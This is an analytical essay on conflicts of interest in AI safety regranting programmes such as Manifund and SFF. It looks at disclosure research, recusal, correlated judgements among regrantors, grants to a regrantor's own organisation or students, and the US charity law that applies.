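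In other respects, regrantors are unlike the students in these experiments. The students earned cash for misleading a stranger, while a regrantor has already decided to make the grant and may not care whether anyone else contributes. The form also includes a question about reservations, which makes it harder to write pure praise. Nanda, for instance, wrote that the work might duplicate tools the Google DeepMind team hoped to release at some point, and that he knew little about McGrath's engineering skills. Nobody has tested whether regrantors who disclose a tie go on to exaggerate.

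Cain also expects disclosure to help experienced readers, such as institutional investors, who have seen enough conflicts to know how much to discount the advice they get. Another regrantor or a professional grantmaker who has read dozens of these write-ups is in a similar position. A donor reading one for the first time lacks that experience, so disclosure is less likely to help them.

Disclosure seems most useful when people can still avoid the conflict. In *Nothing to Declare*, Sah and Loewenstein (2014) asked advisers to help someone guess how many dots in a large grid were filled in. When advisers had no choice about the conflict, disclosure backfired, as before. 67% gave biased advice if they had to disclose, compared with 33% if they didn't. Sah and Loewenstein then let a new group choose between a fair payment scheme and one that rewarded them for misleading the listener. With no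 disclosure, 63% chose the conflict. When advisers knew the listener would find out, only 33% did, and listeners were more often right. In a third experiment, advisers who could decide whether to disclose avoided conflicts almost as often as those who had to disclose.

A regrantor can't undo having mentored someone, but can refuse a fee, turn down a board seat or let someone else make a grant. Kidd, for example, chose to take no money from Catalyze, although he doesn't say whether the prospect of disclosing a fee influenced him. The public question about conflicts may do most of its good by discouraging ties that would be embarrassing to report. Outsiders would not see this benefit, because the grants and fees it prevented would not appear on the site.

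Disclosure can also make advice more persuasive. *The paradox of disclosure* (Sah, 2023) describes recorded consultations between surgeons and more than 250 men with early prostate cancer, for whom surgery and radiation were both reasonable options. Of the patients whose surgeon admitted to a bias towards surgery, 71% had surgery, compared with 26% of the others. In a randomised follow-up with an actor playing the surgeon, the gap was in the same direction but much smaller, at 74% against 65%. Participants took the admission as a sign of expertise. Something similar could easily happen with regrants. Many readers see the disclosure "I mentored this person" as a credential too, and Richardson praised the Timaeus grant for that reason.

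Social pressure is another problem. On a ferry, Sah and her colleagues had a man offer passengers a choice between $5 and a lottery ticket worth less on average. When he recommended the lottery, 20% took it. When he also admitted that he would get a bonus if they took it, 42% did, even though they trusted him less. Many didn't want to deprive him of his bonus or imply that he was biased. Readers of a website feel less pressure than someone face to face with a stranger, but AI safety is a small field, and a regrantor who publicly declines to match a colleague's grant may seem to be accusing them of favouritism.

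Sah found that this pressure fell when a third party disclosed the conflict instead of the adviser. In one experiment, 84% of people followed plainly bad advice after the adviser disclosed the conflict in person, but only 52% did when a third party disclosed it. Manifund could try this by having its staff ask regrantors about their ties and post the answers.

Readers can also overreact to a disclosure. *The Disclosure Penalty and the Altruistic Signal* (Sah and Feiler, 2020) examines whether people punish advisers for disclosing a conflict even when their advice is good. Sah warns that this penalty may lead people to ignore valuable advice. If readers treated every tie as damning, honest regrantors would lose support for good projects, while those who left the disclosure field blank would keep it.

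### Grants that stay private

Publishing the details of some grants could do harm, such as those for work on dangerous technology or for people who would be at risk if others knew about their funding. Manifund recommends that regrantors send these grants to other funders, such as the Long-Term Future Fund, SFF and Open Philanthropy. This keeps Manifund's own record simple, but the record then omits some grants that regrantors thought worth making, and those grants go through the slower funders that regranting was supposed to avoid.

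Manifund has also published a grant whose proposal contained very little information, for reasons of confidentiality. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a regrantor, gave $200,000 to Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, to pilot a new benchmark, or test of what AI models can do. Manifund quotes him as saying that Epoch had done outstanding work and that better benchmarks would help people forecast when AI will reach important abilities. These reasons support funding Epoch and benchmarks in general, but they don't help a reader judge this particular benchmark.

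Richardson, who reviewed the grant for Manifund, understood the need for secrecy but thought the grant was a poor fit for the programme, because other funders could not easily join in without knowing what the project was. He also worried that the benchmark might help AI companies make their models more capable. He noted that OpenAI had commissioned an earlier Epoch benchmark, FrontierMath, and had access to most of it, and he couldn't tell who would own the new one. Richardson did not ask about any tie between Aschenbrenner and Epoch, but any grant is hard to check for conflicts without knowing what it pays for and who will benefit.

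The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) publishes far less about its speculators' grants. Its *Ongoing Speculation Grant Announcement* lists 24 grants worth about $1.7m, giving the organisation, the amount, the charity that received the money and the purpose, which is always general support. It doesn't say which speculator made each grant, why, or what ties they had to the recipient. One recipient, the Effective Institutions Project, appears three times, and readers can't tell whether those grants came from one speculator or several. The names of 18 speculators are public, but nobody outside SFF can match them to grants, so a grant to a speculator's friend would look like any other. SFF does warn that individuals chose these grants, which may not reflect its long-term vision.

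SFF may still consider conflicts, since speculators could tell SFF about their ties in private. Under Open Philanthropy's *Relationship Disclosure Policy*, for example, staff who investigate a grant must disclose any relevant relationship internally, and whoever approves the grant considers it first. Open Philanthropy used to publish these disclosures too, but generally stopped in August 2017 and removed most of the old ones from its website. It had come to think that some of them invaded the privacy of its staff and grantees without good reason.

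Manifund's form asks people to state publicly whom they are dating, and privacy is a serious objection to this. A regrantor might reasonably skip a good grant or leave the field blank rather than answer. Open Philanthropy can keep these relationships private because the person with the conflict doesn't make the final decision. Manifund's staff could also receive disclosures in private, but they usually defer to the regrantor, so they would have to be much more willing to reject grants.

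## Recusal when one person decides alone

A committee can exclude a member who has a conflict of interest and still make the decision. Both SFF and the Long-Term Future Fund do this, but they started with very different rules.

### Recusal on a committee

In SFF's S-Process, recommenders start by reviewing the list of applicants and declaring their conflicts. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who was a recommender in 2021, says the recommenders voted on the declared conflicts at their first meeting, and again whenever a new one came up. A recommender with a conflict could answer questions about the applicant, but otherwise stayed out of the discussion and could not fund the applicant.

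Zvi thought recusal hurt applicants less than one might expect because of how the S-Process divides the money. The software cycles through the recommenders, each giving $1,000 to whichever applicant they think would use it best, until the money runs out. An applicant therefore needs only one enthusiastic recommender rather than a majority. If the applicant's friend stands aside, any of the others can still fund the project.

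Recusal may have affected the 2025 round of the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares among the six recommenders on the main track. Both help run the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which applied in that round. The main track recommended $46,000 for MIRI, while the three recommenders on a separate track about freedom recommended $1,561,000. SFF didn't say who had recused themselves, and the main-track recommenders may instead have preferred other applicants.

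Recusal keeps the conflicted person from spending the money, but they may still influence who gets it. Zvi (2024), in *Thoughts on the Survival and Flourishing Fund 2024 Round*, recalled having well over 100 charities to evaluate and reading most of the applications only once. He felt most confident when he had a hard-to-fake signal, such as excellent work he could check or someone he trusted vouching for the project. A recused colleague who answers questions can provide that kind of signal. Zvi admitted that relying on such signals favours insiders and that he didn't know how to fix it. Applicants also have an incentive to be close to recommenders, but not close enough to require recusal.

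The remaining recommenders may not know much either. In *SFF is very suboptimal* (2026), a recommender from the latest round complained that they lacked information that professional grantmakers have, and that nobody follows an applicant from year to year. SFF's staff replied that recommenders divide up the applications for closer study, but the staff required each recommender to form an opinion on only 50 of about 200.

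It is unclear whether the 2021 procedure still applies. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *S-Process for making grant recommendations* doesn't mention conflicts, and neither do SFF's published instructions for its 2026 round.

The Long-Term Future Fund was more permissive at first. Its members expected to make many grants to people they already knew, so its published draft policy required recusal only for close relatives and for current or recent romantic partners. Members could vote on a grant to a housemate, a close friend or a collaborator, as long as the fund made the tie public when it made the grant. The draft defined a close friendship as spending about four hours a month together, and a significant collaboration as more than 50 hours of work or at least $10,000 at stake. Members didn't have to mention ordinary friendships, and a separate policy covered their own employers. Under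 the draft, Evan Hubinger would probably have had to disclose that he had mentored Jesse Hoogland, but he could still have voted.

Several readers found the draft too lax. One thought it fairly obvious that close friends and active collaborators should recuse themselves. Another saw little downside to recusal, since the recused member could still share what they knew and the others would have to look at the grant more carefully. Recusal would also spare people from having to make a past romance public.

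The fund member who wrote the draft replied that recusal would work badly in practice. Nobody worked for the fund full-time, and the members could spend at most an hour together on each grant. Usually only one or two members knew enough about a project to judge it, and they were also the most likely to have ties to it. If they recused themselves, the fund would have to either pass up some of its best opportunities or take their word that the grant was good. In the second case, the other members' votes would mostly reflect their trust in the recused member, and it would be harder to see who had really made the decision.

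This is a good reason to doubt that recusal produces an independent decision, but it doesn't show that a conflicted member's vote is harmless. The fund later moved closer to its critics' position. EA Funds, which runs it, shared a beta version of an internal policy that makes recusal the default when an applicant is a fund manager's partner, housemate, close friend or close colleague. The recused manager can still offer information, as a referee would. If nobody else can evaluate the application, the fund considers sending it to another good grantmaker. If that is too difficult, the original argument against recusal still applies, and the fund prefers a conflicted evaluation to none, after its leaders have discussed the case. The policy gives the example of an AI safety researcher who lives with the only fund manager who understands the research. The fund might make that grant anyway, perhaps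 after consulting its trustees.

### Whether recusal removes the bias

In the best-known study of this, *Nepotism and Sexism in Peer-Review*, Wennerås and Wold (1997) obtained the scores of 114 applicants for postdoctoral fellowships at the Swedish Medical Research Council in 1995. Five reviewers rated each applicant's scientific competence from 0 to 4. The council did not let reviewers score applicants they were associated with, such as their own former students, so other committee members scored those applicants.

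Wennerås and Wold compared applicants with similar publication records. Those with a tie to a committee member scored 0.22 points higher for competence than those without one, even though the tied member had not scored them. An applicant without ties would have needed the equivalent of about three extra papers in *Nature* or *Science* to close that gap. Men had about the same advantage over women.

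*Persistent Nepotism in Peer-Review* (Sandström and Hällsten, 2008) repeated the analysis with later applications for Swedish medical research funding. The bias against women had disappeared, and women now scored about 10% higher than comparable men. But applicants with ties to a reviewer still had an advantage of about 15%.

Neither study shows why the ties helped. The other reviewers may have wanted to please their colleague or hoped for the same treatment in return. They may also have learned from the colleague, properly, that an applicant was better than their publications suggested. In either case, the colleague influenced the other reviewers even though the council removed the colleague's own score.

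### When nobody else can decide

If a lone regrantor recuses themselves, either someone else takes over or there is no grant. The donor still has the money, so the loss falls mainly on projects that no other funder would have noticed, which are the ones regranting is supposed to find.

SFF's speculators are partly protected from this problem. They decide alone, but each application goes to all of them, and SFF expects them to tell one another what they have decided. A speculator who is friends with an applicant can therefore leave the application to the others, although SFF publishes no rule requiring it. SFF does use a form of recusal afterwards, when the S-Process values each speculation grant. If the speculator who made the grant is also a recommender in that round, the software removes their valuations.

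Manifund's regrantors often find their own projects, so there may be nobody else who knows about the applicant. The platform could check their decisions instead. Manifund has its usual review, and the charity behind it, Manifold for Charity, also has grantees sign an agreement that forbids improper private benefit. This might stop a sham project that exists to pay the regrantor's friend, but it would rarely stop an overgenerous grant to a former student, because that grant can be legal and charitable even if the research is mediocre.

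Manifund's staff could use their veto more often, but they would then have to judge the research themselves. They are also not always detached from the projects they check. Manifund quotes a comment in which Austin Chen approved AI Digest and contributed $10,000 to it at the same time. This is not improper, but a check is less independent when the person doing it also wants to fund the project.

The FTX Future Fund went further by screening grants for conflicts of interest. Its staff were grantmakers, so they could weigh a tie against a project's merits, which a legal check can't do. But they needed to know about the tie, and outsiders could not easily alert them because the fund kept its regrantors' names private. Even with screening, regrantors had reasons not to stand aside, because the fund planned to pay them according to the quality and volume of their grants, and their budgets expired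 after six months.

A regrantor can also hand the case to another regrantor, which avoids spending a donor's money on a friend and preserves the chance of a grant. But neutral regrantors are hard to find in such a small field. The second regrantor probably knows the first, may want a similar favour later, and may have little to go on except the first one's opinion. The Swedish results suggest that a colleague's ties to an applicant can influence the judgement even of people who have no such ties. Handing over also takes time, which Hoogland's team did not have.

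The platform could reduce some of these problems by choosing the second regrantor itself. It could also decide when a handover is worth the trouble. One reader of the Long-Term Future Fund's draft recommended the system in the Australian public service, where officials report a conflict to a senior manager, who decides how to handle it and keeps a record. The manager might require recusal, ask for a second opinion or let the official go ahead. The platform could require a handover for a romantic partner and only a second opinion for a former student.

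### Funding only part of a project

Ryan Kidd tried another approach in late 2024, when a researcher proposed to study the impact of AI safety organisations. Kidd wanted more public analysis of this kind and knew of very little. The researcher had some experience, but Kidd expected the project to be quite hard and thought it might need more money.

Kidd had a stake in what such a study might find. He listed his roles at MATS, LISA and Catalyze, and said he often worked from the offices of FAR Labs. He also regularly funded AI safety projects, whose success, he wrote, "is probably a determining factor in my future status as a Regrantor". He could therefore lose his budget if a study reflected badly on his grantees.

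Kidd paid for only part of the project, both to leave room for other donors and to reduce his conflict of interest. He also asked the researcher to put the key results in a public database and a public post, so that anyone could point out discrepancies.

These precautions suited the case well, because the main danger was probably that a researcher who depended on Kidd's money would go easy on his organisations, rather than that Kidd would favour the applicant. Other donors would make the researcher less dependent on him, and public results would let readers compare the study's treatment of MATS with its treatment of other programmes. Readers would be less likely to notice if the researcher had avoided an awkward question.

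A stake in past grants is harder to deal with, because every regrantor has one. Kidd could have handed the decision to another regrantor who had no role at MATS or LISA, but that person would also have had past grants to defend. An outside donor might be the only neutral funder for a study of what regrantors have achieved.

Kidd doesn't always share the cost when he has a tie. At about the same time, he funded the whole Australian weekend course, although he advised the organiser's group. He explained that the course was cheap, at $459–596 per participant, and that he expected to know more about Australian talent than other funders did. That is a reasonable argument for deciding alone, but doing so removes the second opinion in the cases where a regrantor's ties are closest.

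When a regrantor funds only part of a project, other donors have to agree only if the project can't start without their money. Each project on Manifund has a minimum it must raise, and a regrantor who gives that much has in effect decided alone. When Kidd gave PIBBSS its minimum of $25,000, he wanted other donors to have time to consider it, but his grant could go ahead even if none of them gave anything.

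SFF's matching pledges are stricter. Of the $1,607,000 that SFF recommended for MIRI in 2025, $1,392,000 was a pledge to match outside donations dollar for dollar, so MIRI would get none of that money if outsiders gave nothing. SFF introduced these pledges to encourage other donors and make organisations less dependent on it, but a regrantor with a conflict could also use them.

The earlier model of an unbiased stranger and a friend with a bias of 2 gives an idea of what a second opinion is worth. Each grant again has 3 points at stake. The last two columns show the total gain per good project considered, for different numbers of weak projects considered alongside it.

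| Who has to agree | Funds the weak project | Funds the good project | Gain with one weak project | Gain with three weak projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody, because the friend stands aside | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Friend alone | 31% | 99% | 2.1 | 0.2 |
| Stranger alone | 23% | 77% | 1.6 | 0.3 |
| Both | 7% | 77% | 2.1 | 1.7 |

Requiring both people to agree is far better than relying on either one when weak projects are common. When weak projects are no more common than good ones, requiring agreement does about as well as letting the friend decide, and worse if missing a good project is especially harmful. Simply standing aside gains nothing in either case.

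This calculation assumes that the stranger judges the project independently. If the stranger just trusts the friend, they will fund whatever the friend funds, and the second opinion adds nothing.

### Whether five regrantors are five judges

In February 2026, five regrantors gave a total of $365,000 to Forethought, which studies how to navigate the transition to a world with superintelligent AI. Neel Nanda gave $200,000, Ethan Perez $100,000, Alexandra Bates $50,000, Lauren Mangla $10,000 and Kidd $5,000. Forethought raised nothing from anyone else on Manifund.

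Some of this agreement is probably real evidence. Perez wrote that Forethought's work was among the biggest influences on his safety research and had raised several areas that he and some of his collaborators had not considered. He knew this first-hand, without relying on Nanda. Bates praised Forethought's strategy work and thought it was at least somewhat short of money. SFF's recommenders had also recommended $103,000 for Forethought in 2025, through a different process.

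But the five did not decide independently. Nanda had asked Forethought to apply, and Manifund's list, which runs from newest to oldest, suggests his grant came first, so the others could have seen that he was giving $200,000. Nanda and Perez also provided 82% of the money, while Mangla and Kidd provided 4% between them. Someone may reasonably give $5,000 on much weaker evidence than they would want for $200,000.

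Four of the five, all but Bates, also gave $10,000 each to Transluce, another AI safety organisation, the following month. This is another reason not to treat their opinions as independent, though it doesn't prove that they coordinated, since people often choose round numbers.

The value of extra judges depends on how far they make the same mistakes. Statisticians measure this with a correlation, written ρ, which is 0 if the judges' errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. If n judges are equally accurate and each pair has the same correlation, their average is as reliable as that of

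n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. With a correlation of 0.5, five regrantors are worth only about 1.7 independent ones. With 0.2, they are worth about 2.8. Nobody has measured this correlation for regrantors, but it is unlikely to be zero among people who work in the same field and read each other's write-ups.

Manifund's list also leaves out regrantors who considered Forethought and decided against it, so everyone on the list was bound to agree. SFF reveals a little more about dissent because its recommenders can publicly disendorse a recommendation. In 2025, at least one did so for Zig Zag Technology and at least two did so for Ovelle Bio.

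A grant made by one regrantor can also reflect several people's opinions. Joel Becker was the only regrantor to fund Lyptus Research, a new AI safety group in Sydney, which received $150,000. But he wrote that his colleagues, especially Nate Rush, had heavily influenced his view of the team. If those colleagues reached their views separately, Becker's grant may have had as much independent support as Forethought's. Regrantors who want an independent second opinion could ask for it before they publish their own grant, without saying what they think of the project.

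## Grants to a regrantor's own organisation or students

Manifund lets regrantors give a donor's money to projects they advise or are otherwise involved with "in certain circumstances". It applies a stricter standard before paying out these grants, and generally doesn't let regrantors pay their own salaries. Manifund has also published a looser version of this policy, which lets regrantors give to their own projects subject to more scrutiny, with no mention of salaries. It is unclear which version is in force. Neither version describes the extra scrutiny, so donors can't tell how strict it is.

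The other two programmes have published less on this point. The Future Fund screened for conflicts of interest but announced no specific rule about a regrantor's own projects. It warned that it was less likely to approve grants to organisations that similar funders already supported, which would have counted against many established groups, whoever recommended them.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's description of speculation grants has no such rule either, but the way it pays them limits what a speculator's own organisation can gain. Because the grant is an advance on the next S-Process round, a speculator who recommends Y dollars for an organisation that the round then values at Z has added

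extra money = max(0, Y − Z)

If the organisation is valued at nothing in the main round, it still keeps the whole grant, and the speculator's budget shrinks. But that budget only gives the speculator influence over future grants, and they might care more about their own organisation. The organisation's guaranteed place in the main round could also be worth much more than the grant.

### Dan Hendrycks and AI Frontiers

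Dan Hendrycks is the executive director of the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit research organisation. As a Manifund regrantor, he gave $250,000 to a CAIS project then called AI Safety & Society. The project was a website for articles on AI safety, and was meant to be more careful than social media and quicker than academic journals. It launched as AI Frontiers, with Hendrycks as editor-in-chief.

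According to the proposal, Manifund's *High-quality, timely articles on AI safety*, the money would pay for writers, an editor, a project manager and marketing. Hendrycks wrote that such a platform was needed, that the team had journalism experience, and that outside contributors had already shown interest. He worried about keeping up a steady supply of good articles and finding readers. He explained the amount by saying he had reviewed a budget. Under conflicts of interest, he wrote, "I will be advising this project."

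That disclosure left out a larger tie: Hendrycks ran the organisation behind the project. The proposal on the same page lists him first among the team and gives his job title, so the tie wasn't secret. But someone who read only the conflicts field would have thought he was much less involved than he was. None of the published material suggests that the grant paid Hendrycks himself.

Jesse Richardson included the grant among three he thought were a poor fit for Manifund's programme. He considered it a reasonable use of money and was impressed by the first articles, but argued that donors who value Hendrycks's work at CAIS can give to CAIS directly. Regranting is designed for donors who trust Hendrycks to find and judge AI safety work more generally. Richardson thought this grant mostly served donors who admired CAIS, and said he would be less optimistic about continuing the programme if regrantors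 mainly used it this way. He wanted regrantors to be more sceptical about funding their own projects, but not to rule them out.

According to Manifund's editor's note, Hendrycks disputed the grant's inclusion because AI Frontiers had been running for only a couple of weeks. He thought his earlier grant for the WMDP benchmark would be a better example, because it was similar and there had been more time to judge its merits.

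This reply is reasonable if the question is whether AI Frontiers was a good project, which nobody could know after two weeks. But it doesn't really answer Richardson, who was asking whether donors needed a regrantor to fund it. They wouldn't have needed one even if AI Frontiers could become a great success. Richardson did concede that if it had a big impact, he might come to think that how it was funded mattered less than getting it funded at all.

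Richardson's argument seems to leave out a third sort of donor, one who trusts Hendrycks to know which CAIS project most needs money. The head of an organisation knows its projects better than any outsider could, but a donor can benefit from this knowledge by giving to CAIS without conditions and letting Hendrycks divide the money. CAIS has also asked for donations on Manifund in its own name, to pay for research staff, data and computing, and offered to let funders choose which projects to prioritise.

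It is also hard to fund just one project at an organisation. Outsiders can't tell whether CAIS would have paid for AI Frontiers out of its general funds without the regrant. If so, the regrant freed up $250,000 for something else at CAIS and was in effect a general gift to the organisation. If CAIS would instead have dropped the idea, the regrant made the publication possible.

A regrant to one's own organisation also gives other funders little information. In the earlier model, a good project is worth 13 points, a weak one is worth 7, and a regrantor funds anything they rate at 10 or more. Suppose half of all proposals are good. If a friend with a bias of 2 points funds a project, the chance that it is good rises from 50% to 76%. If a director who overrates their own organisation's projects by 5 points funds one, the chance rises only to 54%, because they would fund 84% of the weak projects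 and nearly all of the good ones. The 5 points are invented, and approval from a director who often turns down their own staff would be more informative. Still, it is harder to see how a director's support for their own project could persuade other people to give, as Hubinger's support for Jesse Hoogland did.

Austin Chen made a similar point about all three grants on Richardson's list. He was grateful for them and thought some of the grantees deserved much more money, but he wrote that grants to well-known organisations don't signal much to the rest of the field, because their quality is "already priced in".

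### The comparison with WMDP

Hendrycks made the WMDP grant in January 2024 to a project led by Alex Pan, a PhD student at Berkeley, and Nat Li, an undergraduate there. They wanted to measure how much knowledge AI models contain that could help someone make weapons or carry out cyberattacks, and then find ways to remove it. According to Manifund's *Removing hazardous knowledge from AIs*, the money would pay outside consultants and contractors to help build the set of test questions.

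The two grants are as similar as Hendrycks suggested, and he disclosed an advisory role in both. The Center for AI Safety's *The WMDP Benchmark* presents the result as the organisation's own release, made with a group of outside experts. Hendrycks was the paper's last author, a position that usually goes to the senior researcher. On his website, Nat Li thanks Hendrycks for supervising him and lists a 2023 paper that he, Pan and Hendrycks wrote with others, so the three had worked together before the grant.

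The WMDP grant fits regranting better than the AI Frontiers grant does. Two students led the project and the money was for outside specialists, whereas the AI Frontiers grant was largely for staff at Hendrycks's own organisation. Hendrycks also gave a reason to fund WMDP quickly. A presidential order had recently asked NIST, the US standards agency, to help develop standards for AI models that could be misused, and he thought research done soon had a much better chance of influencing those standards. He mentioned no such deadline in his write-up for AI Frontiers.

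Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* ranks the WMDP grant among the programme's top hits, so Manifund can hardly believe that a regrantor's involvement alone makes a grant a poor fit. Manifund has also said it would like Hendrycks back as a regrantor, and credits him with both grants in a list of people whose past grants "looked good". This suggests it doesn't hold the AI Frontiers grant against him. But this doesn't refute Richardson, since a grant can look good in hindsight even if the donor could have made it directly.

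The public record of the WMDP grant doesn't show the stricter review that Manifund promises for such projects. Rachel Weinberg, who approved the payment for Manifund, wrote that research like this was definitely within its scope, and didn't mention Hendrycks's role. Manifund may have considered his role in private. Weinberg also had to cut the grant from $280,000 to $190,000, because only that much remained in the pot for regrantors. Other regrantors then could not fund anything more until new money came in.

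### Neel Nanda's students

In May 2026, Nanda paid two of his MATS students for two months' work each on a paper about subliminal learning, in which a language model picks up traits from another model's output even when that output seems unrelated to them. The grant was $19,200 according to Manifund, or $4,800 per student per month, the rate MATS pays. The main MATS programme was not funding the students during that period.

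Nanda called the conflict of interest obvious because he had supervised the paper. In his write-up on Manifund, he said he was not too worried because he would not profit financially and his bar for mentoring people was "noticeably higher" than his bar for funding them. He also thought the paper was great.

The argument about the two bars has these steps:

1. Nanda mentors only people who clear a high bar.
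2. His bar for funding someone is lower.
3. So anyone he mentors also clears the bar for funding, and he would have paid them even without the tie.

This argument has some merit. A mentor who chooses students from applications does so before growing fond of them. Mentoring also takes much of a senior researcher's time, and few people would spend months on a student they thought was mediocre. Nanda's willingness to mentor these two is good evidence that he sincerely thinks highly of them.

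He could still be sincerely wrong about a student, and he sets both bars himself. Suppose his funding bar is 10 points and his mentoring bar is 12. A student he rates at 12 deserves the money if he has overrated them by 1 point, since they are really worth 11, but not if he has overrated them by 3, since they are then worth 9. For a student who only just clears the mentoring bar, the argument works if the gap between the bars is larger than his bias, and outsiders don't know the size of either. Admission to MATS doesn't provide a second opinion, because MATS leaves the choice of scholars largely to the mentors, as Manifund's *MATS funding* explains.

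The bar for mentoring a student also differs from the bar for funding one. A mentor asks whether working with the student is a good use of the mentor's time, and benefits from the work too. MATS tells prospective donors that scholars are often good research assistants and future hires for their mentors, and Nanda has written that mentoring there significantly increased his own impact as well as the scholars'. A funder has to ask what would happen without the grant. An excellent student who can easily get money elsewhere may be well worth mentoring but a poor choice for a grant.

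Other funding may have been available in this case. MATS says the Long-Term Future Fund, Open Philanthropy and several other funders have supported independent research by its alumni. But applying to them can take months, which is a lot of effort for less than $10,000 each.

Nanda's write-up also refers to "work done", so much of the research may have been finished before he paid for it. This would have made the grant easier to judge, since he could assess results rather than a plan. But the grant can't have caused any work that was already finished, unless the students were counting on being paid. It could still have helped in other ways, such as by letting them afford to stay in research.

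The grant is easier to defend than the argument about bars. It was a thirteenth the size of the AI Frontiers grant, another organisation's pay scale determined the amount, and Nanda stated the tie plainly. A donor who disagreed with him would lose little and would know exactly what to object to.

### Funding MATS or funding its students

Evan Hubinger has funded both MATS and students he mentored there, and Manifund prefers the grants to students. Its rule of thumb is that an organisation that has raised more than $1m probably has a public track record and fundraising staff, so big funders should already know about it.

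MATS had passed that point long before. When it appealed for money on Manifund, its latest cohort had 60 scholars at roughly $35,000 each, about $2.1m in total, and Open Philanthropy and SFF were already funding it. It later announced that it needed no more money for its summer 2024 programme. Small donations still had some effect. MATS credited its Manifund donors with paying for 8.5 extra scholars in the winter of 2023–24, at $22,400 each. Nanda seems to share Manifund's view of where small budgets should go. In a community funding round, he gave MATS a token $50, explaining that it was too large an opportunity for that round.

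A grant to a former student raises a greater conflict of interest than a grant to MATS. Hubinger has some stake in MATS because it supplies him with scholars, but he shares that benefit with the 15 other mentors in that cohort. A grant to a former student goes entirely to someone he has taught and whose success reflects on him. Manifund prefers the grants with the closer tie because it thinks they are more likely to go to people whom nobody else would fund.

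That preference is sensible as long as the students really are obscure. MATS students may be becoming less so, because a place at MATS is now a credential that any funder can recognise. The programme had 1,220 applicants for the summer of 2024 and expected to accept 3–5% of them, and its alumni have gone on to work at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

Funding one's own students is also unfair to students with other mentors. Two students in the same cohort may be equally good and equally short of money, but only one has a mentor with a regranting budget. The other student's mentor can recommend them to a regrantor, but that regrantor will know less about them. A regrantor could reduce this problem by asking other mentors to recommend students before deciding whom to fund.

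### What US charity law forbids

Manifund's money passes through a US charity, so the law sets a minimum standard for all of these grants. The law mainly covers people enriching themselves or their families, and applies much less to favouritism towards students or colleagues.

| Rule | Whom it concerns | What it forbids |
|---|---|---|
| Private benefit | Anyone | Using a charity's money for private rather than public purposes |
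| Excess benefit | People with substantial influence over the charity, and their families | Paying them more than they give in return |
| Payments from donor-advised funds | Donors, their advisers, and the families and businesses of both | Any grant, loan or pay to them, even at a fair price |
| Benefits from donor-advised funds | Donors, their advisers and related parties | Grants that bring them more than an incidental benefit |

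The private-benefit rule applies to every grant, and Manifold for Charity includes it in its grant agreement. The agreement also forbids private inurement, in which insiders take a charity's money for themselves.

Section 4958 of the US tax code taxes excess-benefit transactions, in which a charity gives an insider something worth more than what it gets back. A charity may pay its director a fair salary, but if it pays $150,000 for work worth $100,000, the director owes a tax on the $50,000 excess.

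The rules are stricter for donor-advised funds. Donors to these funds no longer own the money but can give non-binding advice on where it goes, according to *Taxes on Taxable Distributions From Donor Advised Funds Under Section 4966*, a notice of proposed rules (Federal Register, 2023). Congress added special rules in 2006 because it was worried about such accounts. Under the U.S. Code's *Taxes on excess benefit transactions*, the whole amount of any grant, loan or pay from the fund to a donor or adviser counts as an excess benefit. If the fund pays its adviser $100,000 for work worth $100,000, the excess is still $100,000. The 2023 notice extends the list to family members and to entities in which these people hold a stake of more than 35%.

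Another rule covers grants to other people that indirectly benefit the donor or adviser. According to the Council on Foundations' *Prohibited Benefits from Donor Advised Funds*, those who recommend such a grant or gain from it owe a tax of 125% of the benefit, and a manager who knowingly approves it owes 10% of the benefit.

The tax code has no category for regrantors, and it is unclear how far the rules for donor-advised funds apply to them. The code counts as an adviser anyone whom a donor appoints or designates to advise on the donor's money. According to Manifund's *Ways to give*, donors can give to a general pool, which Manifund uses to recruit regrantors and raise the budgets of those with strong records. A regrantor funded from this pool looks more like an expert chosen by the charity than a donor's adviser. But donors can also give to a particular regrantor's budget or nominate a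 new regrantor, who then looks much more like a donor's adviser. The rules fit best when regrantors put in their own money, because the donor and the adviser are then the same person.

Chen once told a donor that Manifund acts as a donor-advised fund when it accepts a donation and passes it on to a group like MATS. The comment was casual and concerned only that service, so it doesn't settle the legal status of regranting budgets.

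SFF's position is clearer in one respect, because most speculation grants come from a donor-advised fund that Jaan Tallinn finances. SFF also describes speculators' suggestions as non-binding, which is the legal status of a donor's advice. It is unclear whether speculators advise on Tallinn's behalf or on SFF's.

Even on the strictest reading, most of the grants in this section would probably be legal. A charity's director doesn't normally own a stake in it, so a grant to CAIS is not a payment to Hendrycks. The list of related people includes relatives but not students, so it doesn't cover Nanda's or Hubinger's students. The clearest danger would be a regrantor using a grant to pay their own salary, because on the strict reading even a modest, well-earned salary would be an excess benefit. Manifund's general ban on such payments avoids this problem.

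### Who gains, who checks and what the donor expected

Since the law permits so much, donors need another way to judge which of these grants are acceptable, and it helps to ask how much the regrantor gains. The worst case is a regrantor who pays themselves. A grant to the regrantor's own organisation is less serious, but it can strengthen their position as its head and spare them some fundraising. Nanda gained less than that from funding his students' pay, and Hendrycks probably gained less from funding the consultants who worked on WMDP than from funding a new publication with its own staff.

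Another useful question is whether other funders have looked at the project. Three other regrantors contributed to Hoogland's grant, although some of them relied partly on Hubinger. Richardson criticised three grants, including the one to AI Frontiers, and Chen listed having a single regrantor among the patterns he saw in them. A regrantor who believes in their own organisation's project can leave the funding to other regrantors, and some may already do so. In Manifund's list of grants for the 2025 cycle, the team behind *AI 2027* received $5,000 each from Chen, Nanda and Ryan Kidd, but nothing from Thomas Larsen, who works there. None of the 146 titles in that list names an organisation that the regrantor is known to run. Grants like the one to AI Frontiers therefore seem to be rare, although titles wouldn't reveal an advisory role.

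The donor's expectations probably matter most. Someone who gives Hendrycks a budget because they admire CAIS, knowing he may spend it there, has no reason to feel misled. A donor to the general pool who has read that regrantors find projects the big funders have missed might reasonably be annoyed to learn that $250,000 went to a regrantor's own organisation. Manifund's published rule gives donors some warning, but few are likely to read it as a forecast of where their money will go. A disclosure in the write-up comes too late, after the donor has given the money. Manifund could avoid much of this trouble by asking regrantors, before donors commit money, whether they expect to fund their own organisations or students.

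## To whom a regrantor answers

Donors who give through Manifund can't veto their regrantor's grants. Manifund thinks consulting donors on each grant would make more work for everyone without improving the grants much. A donor who learns that a regrantor plans to fund a former student can complain or stop giving, but can't block the payment.

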